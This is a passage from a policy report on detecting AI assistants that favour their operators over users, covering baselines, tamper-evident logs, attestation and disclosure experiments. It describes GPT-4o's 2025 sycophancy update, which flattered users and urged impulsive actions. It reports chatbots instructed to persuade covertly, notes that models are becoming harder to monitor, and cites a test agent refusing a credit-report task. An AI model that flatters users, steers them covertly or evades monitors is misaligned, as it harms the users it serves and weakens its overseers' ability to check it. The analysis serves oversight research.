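Detecting gradual drift requires a fixed baseline. Suppose the share starts at 20% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point a day. An operator that samples 1,000 cases a day and compares each day with the previous one will almost never notice, because the daily change is far smaller than the sampling error. If the operator compares each day with the original 20% instead, the odds of an alarm within three weeks are roughly even. Lange asks developers to set thresholds for gradual drift as well as sudden failures,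 which in practice means keeping the original baseline.

### From a shift to a breach

An alarm over a rise from 20% to 26% is a reason to look for the cause, but the rise does not prove disloyalty. The owner may have cut the fund's fees, a competing fund may have closed, or the update may have attracted clients whom the fund suits better. The old figure could also have been too low.

One good way to check whether an update has changed an assistant's recommendations is to run the same stored cases through the old and new versions, which rules out changes in the clients or the market as the cause. Suppose that among 1,000 cases, 80 switch to the owner's fund and 20 switch away from it. If the update had no systematic effect, the two numbers should be roughly equal, with a standard error of about 10 cases in their difference. The actual difference is 60, so the update is almost certainly responsible.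 The investigator still has to find out whether the new version favours the owner or simply gives better advice, by comparing the funds and examining what the developers were trying to achieve. The test also requires the operator to keep the old version and the stored cases, in logs that outsiders can trust.

An absence of losses also doesn't show that the assistant is loyal. Even if the owner's fund is as cheap as its rivals and performs just as well, an operator that trained the assistant to favour it for revenue is in breach, like a trustee whose self-interested investment succeeds. On Lange's account, the wrong is making the decision under a conflict of interest, so correcting the assistant's behaviour can leave the breach in place. An operator could bring the fund's share of recommendations back down to 20% and make its next decision about the assistant under the same conflict. Recommendation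 statistics can help an investigator decide where to look for a conflict, but the evidence of it is in how the operator trains and rewards the system.

### The April 2025 sycophancy update

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT went wrong even though OpenAI was tracking several metrics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so this was drift from what the company had promised, although it happened in a single step.

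The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI missed several warnings before launch. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the model.

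OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the model's use for two days and by Sunday considered the problem clear. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full response therefore took about five days, with a partial fix after three or four. Reporting took no time because OpenAI both found the problem and had the power to fix it.

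A regulator with standing access to live data could hardly have acted much faster. It could have made more difference before the launch if it had known about the testers' doubts and noticed that nobody was measuring sycophancy. A simple test would have been to ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changed. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

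The episode looks mainly like a lapse of care. OpenAI trusted users' approval as a guide to their interests, and reversed the update within days of discovering the mistake. It also fell short on candour, though less seriously. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes.

### Disagreement about best interests

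Users' ratings are a poor measure of their interests, but there is no agreed replacement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Some users want blunt criticism of a business plan, while others want encouragement. A user who is delusional may ask for the opposite of what is good for them.

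When users' interests conflict, Benthall and Shekman draw on the duty of impartiality, which trustees and company directors already owe. A trustee may give some beneficiaries' interests more weight than others', as long as the weighting is not based on self-interest or favouritism. A regulator could apply a version of this duty to an AI system by checking whether the operator treats users differently according to the revenue they bring in. It would not have to settle what is best for everyone.

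Test designers also have to take sides on what an agent should do. In one of Greenwood's scenarios, a user asked for a credit report on a man named John Doe to give to a bank. The agent refused on privacy grounds and failed the test, because the expected response was to produce the report carefully, with sources. Greenwood admits this refusal is the most defensible of the failures discussed, and plenty of people would agree with the agent.

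Monitoring is most defensible for behaviour that almost everyone would call disloyal or careless, such as taking hidden commissions or making purchases above a limit the user set. For more contested behaviour, the operator should at least publish the definition of users' interests that its metrics use, so that users and regulators can dispute it.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Most of these methods assume that an observer can tell what a system is doing. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests the most capable models before release, calls the degree to which this is possible a system's monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026). The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

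UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI agent watches another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A guardian model works in much the same way. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An operator should therefore not assume that a guardian that works on today's assistant will work on the next one.

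The count of fund recommendations is less exposed to this problem because it relies only on what the assistant told its clients. But if a model's reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its behaviour, investigators trying to find out why the count rose will have to depend more on the operator's records of what it changed in the system, when, and for what purpose.

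## Keeping logs that outsiders can trust

When a monitor shows that an assistant has started to favour its owner's fund, an investigator has to find out what changed inside the company. Most of the evidence is in the operator's log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, produced and did. But the operator writes and stores the log, and may have good reason to edit it before anyone else reads it.

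### What the log has to contain

Suppose a regulator wants to reconstruct one suspicious recommendation from the fund assistant. It would need at least these items:

| Item | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Time of each event | Shows whether the assistant disclosed its owner's stake before the client bought |
| Versions of the model and its standing instructions | Lets the investigator rerun the case on the same system |
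| Input, including stored facts about the client | Shows what information the assistant had |
| Output | Shows what the assistant told the client |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | Shows which fund it bought, for how much and from which account |
| Approvals | Shows who approved the purchase, and exactly what they approved |
| Commercial settings, such as commissions and sponsored rankings | Shows whether the operator gained from the recommendation |
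| Changes to the monitoring system | Shows whether the operator stopped looking |

Published log formats cover much of this, but with some gaps. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) set out a format for AI agents that write software or handle support cases. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that actually ran, which can differ, but both fields are optional. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that a draft internet standard for authorising agents lists seven minimum fields, which include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that the assistant placed an order without showing which fund it bought.

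Neither list has a field for commercial settings, understandably, since both are mainly about agents that exceed their permissions or stray from their tasks. But for the duty of loyalty, those settings may be the most important row in the table. In the Schwab case, the motive lay in how the company set the cash percentages.

Operators can also easily forget to log changes to the monitoring system. If the fund assistant's operator raised the alarm threshold from three to five standard errors above the baseline, the chance of catching the rise from 20% to 26% on the first day would fall from 94% to about 41%. The log of the assistant's conversations would not show why the alarms had stopped.

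An operator that builds on another company's model may not have all this information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on what a recruitment system needs in order to comply with the EU's AI Act. The company that builds the finished system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's maker holds some of the technical evidence.

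### How long operators must keep it

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The log must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, carry out post-market monitoring, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes specific fields for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, but not for other high-risk systems, such as credit scoring. The biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

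Article 19, which Spain's AI supervisory agency reproduces in its record-keeping guide (AESIA, 2025), requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 applies the same rule to deployers, the companies that use these systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

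None of this applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says compliance was more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late. A standard for AI system logging was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

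Keeping logs for six months is long enough to investigate some breaches but far too short for others. OpenAI identified its sycophancy problem within days, but Wealthfront failed to monitor for wash sales for more than three years, and Schwab's misleading statements continued for about 44 months. If a robo-adviser deleted each log entry after six months, an investigator arriving at the end of a 44-month breach would find entries from only the last six. By the time of Schwab's 2022 settlement, no entries from the period of the breach would remain.

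Deleting logs on a rolling schedule also destroys the original baseline. If the share of recommendations for the owner's fund rose from 20% by a tenth of a percentage point a day, the oldest surviving entries after a year would show about 38%. An investigator could easily mistake that for the normal rate.

A regulator could argue that the "appropriate" period for a pension adviser is years, since six months is only a minimum. But keeping conversations that long puts confidentiality at risk. A reasonable compromise would be to delete conversations fairly early but keep version histories, commercial settings and aggregate counts for many years, because those contain little about any individual.

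The copies that model vendors keep are a poor backup. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. OpenAI also lets some customers opt out of retention. Vendors keep these logs to catch misuse by customers, not to preserve evidence of an operator's breach.

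### How to reveal an edited log

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. To protect a log, the operator hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash, which links them all in a chain. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the formula as

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

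where rᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and the double bar means "joined to".

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. To get each new hash, multiply the previous one by 7, add a number that stands for the entry, and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 500.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version 10 goes live | 7 × 500 + 10 = 3,510 | 510 |
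| 2. Staff set the boost for the owner's fund to 25 | 7 × 510 + 25 = 3,595 | 595 |
| 3. Assistant recommends the owner's fund to client 40 | 7 × 595 + 40 = 4,205 | 205 |

That evening the operator deposits the latest hash, 205, with an outside party. Months later, the operator changes entry 2 to show a boost of 0. If it leaves the old hashes in place, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 570 for entry 2 where the log has 595, and can see which entry was altered.

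A more careful operator would also recompute the later hashes. The altered log would then be internally consistent and end in 030, so nobody could detect the change without the deposited hash, 205. Comparing the two hashes reveals the change but does not show the auditor which entry is false. Deleting entry 2 would also be detectable, because the chain would then end in 610.

The toy rule is much too weak for real use. If the operator hid the boost and also changed the client's number from 40 to 215, the chain would still end in 205. Nobody knows a practical way to find a match like that for a real hash function such as SHA-256.

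*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain as the outside party, but says that trusted timestamping services, transparency logs and other append-only records may provide similar properties. How often the operator deposits a hash matters more than which of these it uses, because an operator that deposits one once a day can rewrite that day's entries until it makes the deposit. The operator could also keep two versions of the log, deposit a hash for each, and later produce the more flattering one. The outside party should therefore accept only one hash per log for each period.

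### False and missing entries

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that nobody left anything out. If the operator in the example had never logged the boost, it would still have a valid chain of two entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal. As Zhao points out, no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded, so an auditor has to check for missing entries separately from altered ones.

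The remedy is to compare the log with a record that someone else writes. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm's written policy covers only external emails with attachments. For each one, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the file, and an authorisation server must have recorded that permission. The auditor has the agent's own log, the server's log of permissions, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

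For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent logged that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server has no record of a matching permission. That single email contradicts the firm's claim, provided the server's log is complete for that period. For a third email, the agent's log lists no permission and the firm has lost an hour of the server's log in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot tell whether it contradicts the claim.

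As the case shows, one authenticated exception to an operator's promise can prove a breach even if half the other records are missing. To prove that it kept the promise, the operator has to show that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Regulators should therefore be wary when an operator offers a log with no violations as evidence of loyalty.

Independent records are easier to find for some systems than for others. An investigator could compare the fund assistant's log with a broker's record of orders and the fund's record of commissions paid. A companion chatbot mostly produces conversation, so the only independent record may be the user's own copy.

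### Proving which model ran

The model version in a log is also only the operator's claim. The operator might have served a cheaper model, or one it had retrained to favour its own products. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware showing which software or model is running, can link the log to the model that actually ran. The developer first publishes a hash of the approved model. The operator then runs the model in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware measures what is running and signs the measurement. An outsider checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash. If the operator attaches a signed measurement to each output and logs it, the outsider can check each entry individually.

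The largest models are hard to fit into an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes spot checks instead. The operator runs the model on ordinary hardware, divides its layers into blocks, and records the values that pass from one block to the next. It sends hashes of those values to the client at the time, so it cannot change the values later. The client then picks a block at random, and an enclave recomputes only that block and compares the results.

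Random checks can catch even occasional substitution. If an operator uses the wrong model for one request in 50, and a check always detects it, a client who checks 100 random requests has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of catching at least one substitution. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically and reveal nothing else, could do the same without special hardware. But Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes for a single token (a word or part of one) from a fairly small model.

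Even perfect attestation of the model would miss some disloyal changes. OpenAI's first fix for sycophancy changed the model's standing instructions but not the model itself, and an operator could introduce a bias the same way. The operator could also insert sponsored products after the model has finished its response. Attestation would therefore have to cover the instructions and the ranking code as well.

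### What companies could provide now

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy is a useful guide to which of these methods are available. It rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. The ratings draw on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technical basis in use now | 15 | Tracing requests to accounts; signing tool calls; suspending access |
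| Two to three years away | 2 | Attesting that a model ran in an enclave |
| Needs research, perhaps five to ten years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

Ansari counts fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as ready, but a mechanism qualifies if a major provider already sells the underlying technology, whether or not outsiders could rely on it. Reports of capability tests qualify, for example, although no vendor cryptographically signs the results. The fifteen exclude the three cryptographic methods that would give an outsider the most information about which model ran.

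The ratings also depend on the deployer reporting honestly and applying the controls it claims to apply, which an operator in breach of its duty of loyalty may not do. When Ansari reassessed the mechanisms against a dishonest deployer with moderate resources, only enclave attestation and the signing of tool calls rated as adequate. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Vendors do not yet offer enclave attestation as part of their model services. They do offer signing, but mainly so that their own systems can recognise their models' earlier output, and a third party cannot use it to verify where a record came from.

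These are largely one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

### Logging is not oversight

A company can keep an excellent log and still have nobody able to intervene. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, distinguish two duties in the AI Act. Article 12 requires a system to record events, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system during use and, where appropriate, override or interrupt it.

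In one of their invented examples, an AI support agent reads a customer's ticket, applies a 14-day refund policy and denies the refund, all in 17 seconds. The record lists the model, the policy and the team responsible, but no human reviewer. An investigator could use it to reconstruct the decision later, but no person was in a position to stop the denial when it happened.

Their proposal, agentic process evidence, is meant to connect the two. When an agent finishes a piece of work, a separate program signs a statement linking the result to the logs of every session that produced it. A gate checks the statement against the company's policies before the result takes effect. If the evidence is missing or fails the check, the gate blocks the result or refers it to a person. The fund assistant's operator could use such a gate to hold each order until the record showed that the assistant had disclosed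 its owner's stake.

Kainan and Hershman describe the design but do not report on its use in practice, and they built it mainly for software development. For support cases, their format lets a company omit the session log if it contains another company's product secrets, which could remove the conversation an investigator needs. The design keeps the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach, but the operator controls both and writes the policies that the gate enforces.

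## What users can see

The operator controls the logs, but users took part in every conversation and can check some of the record if the operator shows it to them. The 2025 proposal leaves open what users should see, and there are four main possibilities.

| Shown to the user | A good version contains | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That monitoring exists | What the operator collects, what it checks for, who can read the data and for how long | Hold back sensitive information, or leave |
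| A record of what the AI did | Each recommendation or action, its basis, the alternatives, the cost and who approved it | Correct mistakes, support a claim |
| Notice of conflicts and changes | Who pays the operator for what; what will change, when and why | Discount the advice, get a second opinion, leave before the change |
| Alerts about problems | What went wrong, which actions it affected, what it cost and how to get redress | Reverse a transaction, complain, claim compensation |

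A notice about monitoring matters partly because, as Lange points out, a company that can detect what its users cannot has a form of power over them. The notice should say what the monitor looks for, because a client might reasonably worry about a fund assistant that checks for fraud but never for favouritism towards its owner's funds. The notice is also a promise to monitor, and the SEC penalised Wealthfront for breaking that kind of promise.

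The record is most useful when it arrives with the advice. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has published principles for AI financial products, which say that a product making a recommendation should state the main basis for it, its limitations and at least one alternative, without waiting for the user to ask. A client who sees that the assistant has wrongly recorded them as having no debts can correct the error before buying anything. The client should also be able to download the record, because the operator can't edit a copy that the client holds. Where possible, the record should rely on logged facts, such as fees and commissions, rather than the assistant's own explanation of why it made the recommendation.

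Consumer Reports calls for disclosure at the point of recommendation, even if users were given the information when they opened their account. It does not consider a generic line such as "this is not investment advice" sufficient on its own. Lange's duty of candour requires advance notice of changes to the system, reasons that users can understand, and a reasonable transition period. Users should also be able to keep their history, in portable form where possible. Lange would also bar assistants from making commitments their developers can't keep, such as a companion app's promise always to be there.

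Lange wants operators to tell users about "material" changes, including updates that alter behaviour and revisions to a system's persona or memory. But this relies on the operator recognising that a change is material, which OpenAI failed to do with its sycophantic update. A better rule would require operators to notify users whenever the old and new versions give different answers to more than a set share of stored cases.

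### Rights that users already have

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and ask why the company uses it and who receives it. The company normally has a month to reply. A client could use this right to obtain their conversations with the fund assistant and the profile it built of them. If the company makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, it must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved, although it may object that this would reveal trade secrets. The operator's commission on a fund is probably not personal data about the client, so even a reply that included every message could omit the operator's financial motive for recommending the fund.

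Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. From December 2027, this right would help a rejected loan applicant. It would not help the fund client, because investment advice is not high-risk under the Act and the client made the decision to buy.

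Both rights depend on the user making a request and concern only one person's case, so neither would reveal that the owner's fund had risen from 20% to 26% of all recommendations.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines ask endorsers to disclose connections that might affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but don't know whether regulators will enforce them that way.

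### The coin-jar experiment

Notices of conflicts of interest are based on the assumption that people make better decisions when they know about the conflicts. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain gives the full results in a doctoral dissertation with the same title.

In the experiment, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's written suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and guessed its value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group did too, but advisers in the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, estimators learned about this conflict of interest from a note in large bold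 type under the suggestion.

| Average per round | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

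Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more when they knew of the conflict, but the advice had risen by $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have inflated their advice to offset the discount they expected, or may have felt less guilty about exaggerating because the estimator "had been warned".

It is less certain that estimators were harmed than that advisers exaggerated. The drop in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly the average true value of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off.

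A follow-up study with 261 people fixed some of these problems by using real houses in Pittsburgh, giving estimators much more information, and keeping each pair together for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394. Estimators again earned less with disclosure (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

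Loewenstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people advised to take the worse draw, 52% did so when advisers hid this interest and 81% did so when advisers disclosed it. People trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. They were less likely to follow the bad advice if an outside source told them about the conflict privately, if they had time to think, or if they chose out of the adviser's sight.

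Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of branded and generic drugs. A federal law had little effect on drug companies' average payments to doctors, but led them to pay larger amounts to fewer doctors. Disclosure can therefore change what advisers do even if their clients never read it, though fewer prescriptions are not necessarily better for patients.

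### Disclosure in AI conversations

These results may not carry over to AI. A chatbot presumably feels no guilt that a warning could relieve, and users may worry less about insulting it. Recent experiments tested AI systems directly, and the question now matters in practice because of advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026.

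*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers to choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
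| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the published errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study. Unlike the human advisers, the models did not persuade harder when the sponsorship was visible, though they occasionally presented it as a sign of quality.

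Salvi and colleagues found that users' choice of sponsored books was most strongly associated with the chatbot adding caveats to the other books or describing them flatly. A user who sees a "Sponsored" label on one book cannot tell from it that the chatbot has undersold another. *Just Ask for a Table* found that users could defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short prompt asking for a table. A table may help because it gives every option the same space, which is a good reason to show alternatives that way in the user's record.

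More specific disclosures have done more to reduce a chatbot's influence on users. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. Article 50 of the AI Act, which took effect for chatbots on 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but this experiment suggests that users gain more from knowing what the AI is trying to do.

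*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that flagged manipulative tactics during a conversation and explained the chatbot's hidden incentive. Among 488 participants, those who saw these warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those who did not.

Warnings did much less against flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less convinced they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. Lange had argued that warnings at sign-up fail because users forget them or assume the current conversation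 is an exception. This banner stayed on screen throughout and still failed, which supports Lange's view that the developer has to correct the flattery itself.

People seem able to use a disclosure that identifies a specific purpose or tactic, but not a general caution. However, the experiments measured different things, and each covered a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect they found may fade as users get used to the notice. They also want such disclosures to be binding and auditable, because the company could misstate its purpose. Bias from training is even harder to disclose, since there may be no instruction to quote.

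### Why disclosure is not enough

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that even a user who can weigh a disclosure needs an acceptable alternative. With an AI agent, the user may never see the options it rejected, and may have allowed it to act without asking. If the agent books a hotel overnight, the user won't read the notice about commissions before the purchase. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want a duty of loyalty that governs the agent's conduct. They propose four obligations for companies: disclose commercial relationships, avoid steering that materially harms users, get informed consent before using data for other purposes, and obtain approval before certain high-stakes actions.

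The experiments suggest that disclosure alone is not enough. Even the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed users left about half the chatbot's influence intact. A law that required only disclosure would let an operator keep favouring its own funds as long as it said so. Disclosure is still worth having, because it gives users a reason to leave and leaves evidence of what the company told them. Loewenstein and colleagues consider it desirable in itself, but warn against letting it replace efforts to remove the conflict of interest.

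### What to keep from users

Some monitoring data belongs to other people. An agent that manages a user's email also handles messages from everyone who writes to that user, and a fund assistant's monitor compares thousands of clients. The operator can publish aggregate figures, such as the share of clients to whom it recommended its own fund, without showing anyone's conversation. It should leave out groups so small that a figure would identify someone.

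Exact alarm thresholds can also reasonably be kept from users. A fund company that pays for recommendations could use them to keep its share of recommendations just below the level that prompts an inquiry. But the operator sets the thresholds, so it could do the same even if they are secret. Users should know what the operator measures, and a regulator should also know the exact thresholds.

Too many alerts would also make users ignore the important ones. Suppose an operator checks a million users a month, of whom 1,000 have a real problem. A check that catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones. Only about one alert in 23 would be correct. The operator should usually confirm a problem before alerting the people it affects, unless the delay could cause irreversible harm, as with a pending payment.

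Presentation also matters. Smith and colleagues first tried a permanent side panel that listed every tactic and incentive detected so far. In interviews, 12 early users said the amount of information was overwhelming, and they rarely used the panel. They preferred short tags under individual messages, with details they could open, so the final version had no panel.

### Complaints as a signal

A complaint button can turn what users notice into monitoring data. It should appear beside each entry in the user's record and send the entry's identifier, the model version and the user's reason. With the user's consent, it could also send the conversation. An investigator could then find the matching log entry and see whether complaints cluster around one update or product.

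Suppose the fund assistant makes 100,000 recommendations a week and normally receives 20 complaints. The count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off at 34 complaints. If an update doubled the expected number to 40, the alarm would have roughly an 85% chance of going off in the first week. This assumes that people complain independently, which could be false if a post is widely shared or a group organises a campaign.

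Complaints best reveal problems that users can recognise, such as an unauthorised purchase or a companion whose personality has changed, but they are a poor measure of loyalty. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people using the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and the figure fell to 14.6% when the chatbot persuaded covertly. If complaints followed the same pattern, an operator could cut them by about a third by making its steering subtler. Operators should therefore also show a random sample of users the alternatives to a past recommendation and the commissions behind it, and ask whether they would still choose the same product.

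The operator also controls the complaint system and may be tempted to delete or reclassify complaints. It should give each user who complains a numbered, dated receipt containing a copy of the complaint. A regulator could then compare users' receipts with the operator's log, and would have evidence of when the operator first learned of the problem.

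## How regulators get access

A regulator that has users' complaint receipts still needs access to the operator's log to compare the two. The 2025 proposal calls for monitoring systems that regulators can access, which could mean any of five arrangements. The regulator could request documents, receive scheduled reports, have standing access to query the monitoring data, place examiners inside the company, or accredit outside assessors to inspect the system. These arrangements differ mainly in whether the regulator has to suspect something before it can look.

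### Documents on request

A regulator can request documents with very little effort and obtain almost anything the company has written down, including design analyses like those that became evidence against Schwab. But the regulator has to know what to ask for. A request for Schwab's trading records, for example, would have missed those analyses. A company can also interpret a request narrowly, answer it late, or hide one important memo among thousands of unimportant ones.

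Under the EU's AI Act, regulators get access mainly by requesting it. National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce much of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers of high-risk systems must give these authorities full access to the documentation and the data sets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require it. Where appropriate, this includes access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the authority's software query the provider's computers. Authorities may also use some of their inspection powers remotely.

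The API clause is the closest these provisions come to standing access, but it covers the data used to build a system, not records of its later operation. An authority could use it to learn that a credit-scoring model's training data contained few young borrowers, but would need other powers to read last week's credit decisions. The authority could at least check what the provider had promised to measure, because the documentation includes the monitoring plan.

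Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. First, it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Second, it must have exhausted the tests and audits possible with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The first condition is the bigger obstacle to investigating disloyalty, because those requirements do not include loyalty. An authority could not demand the code just to find out whether a ranking formula favours the owner's products.

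The existing financial supervisor is normally the authority for high-risk systems that banks and other regulated financial institutions use in their financial services. This is sensible because the supervisor already knows the company and can read its accounts.

### Which regulator can ask

The European Union rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act in July 2026, in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the only body that can enforce the Act against an AI system whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind it (a model that can do many kinds of task). The Office also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include many systems that financial institutions provide.

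OpenAI's ChatGPT would therefore come under the AI Office, while a companion app that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model would normally come under a national authority. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the Office's control has to send the Office a reasoned request with the facts and the provisions at issue. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. In that time, the hypothetical booking agent, which makes 10,000 bookings a day, would make about 1.2 million.

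Once the Office acts, it can send a simple request for information, which a company may decline, although a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine. It can also demand information by formal decision and fine a company that refuses. To force an answer, it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 million a day (€3.65 billion a year), that is up to €500,000 for each day of delay.

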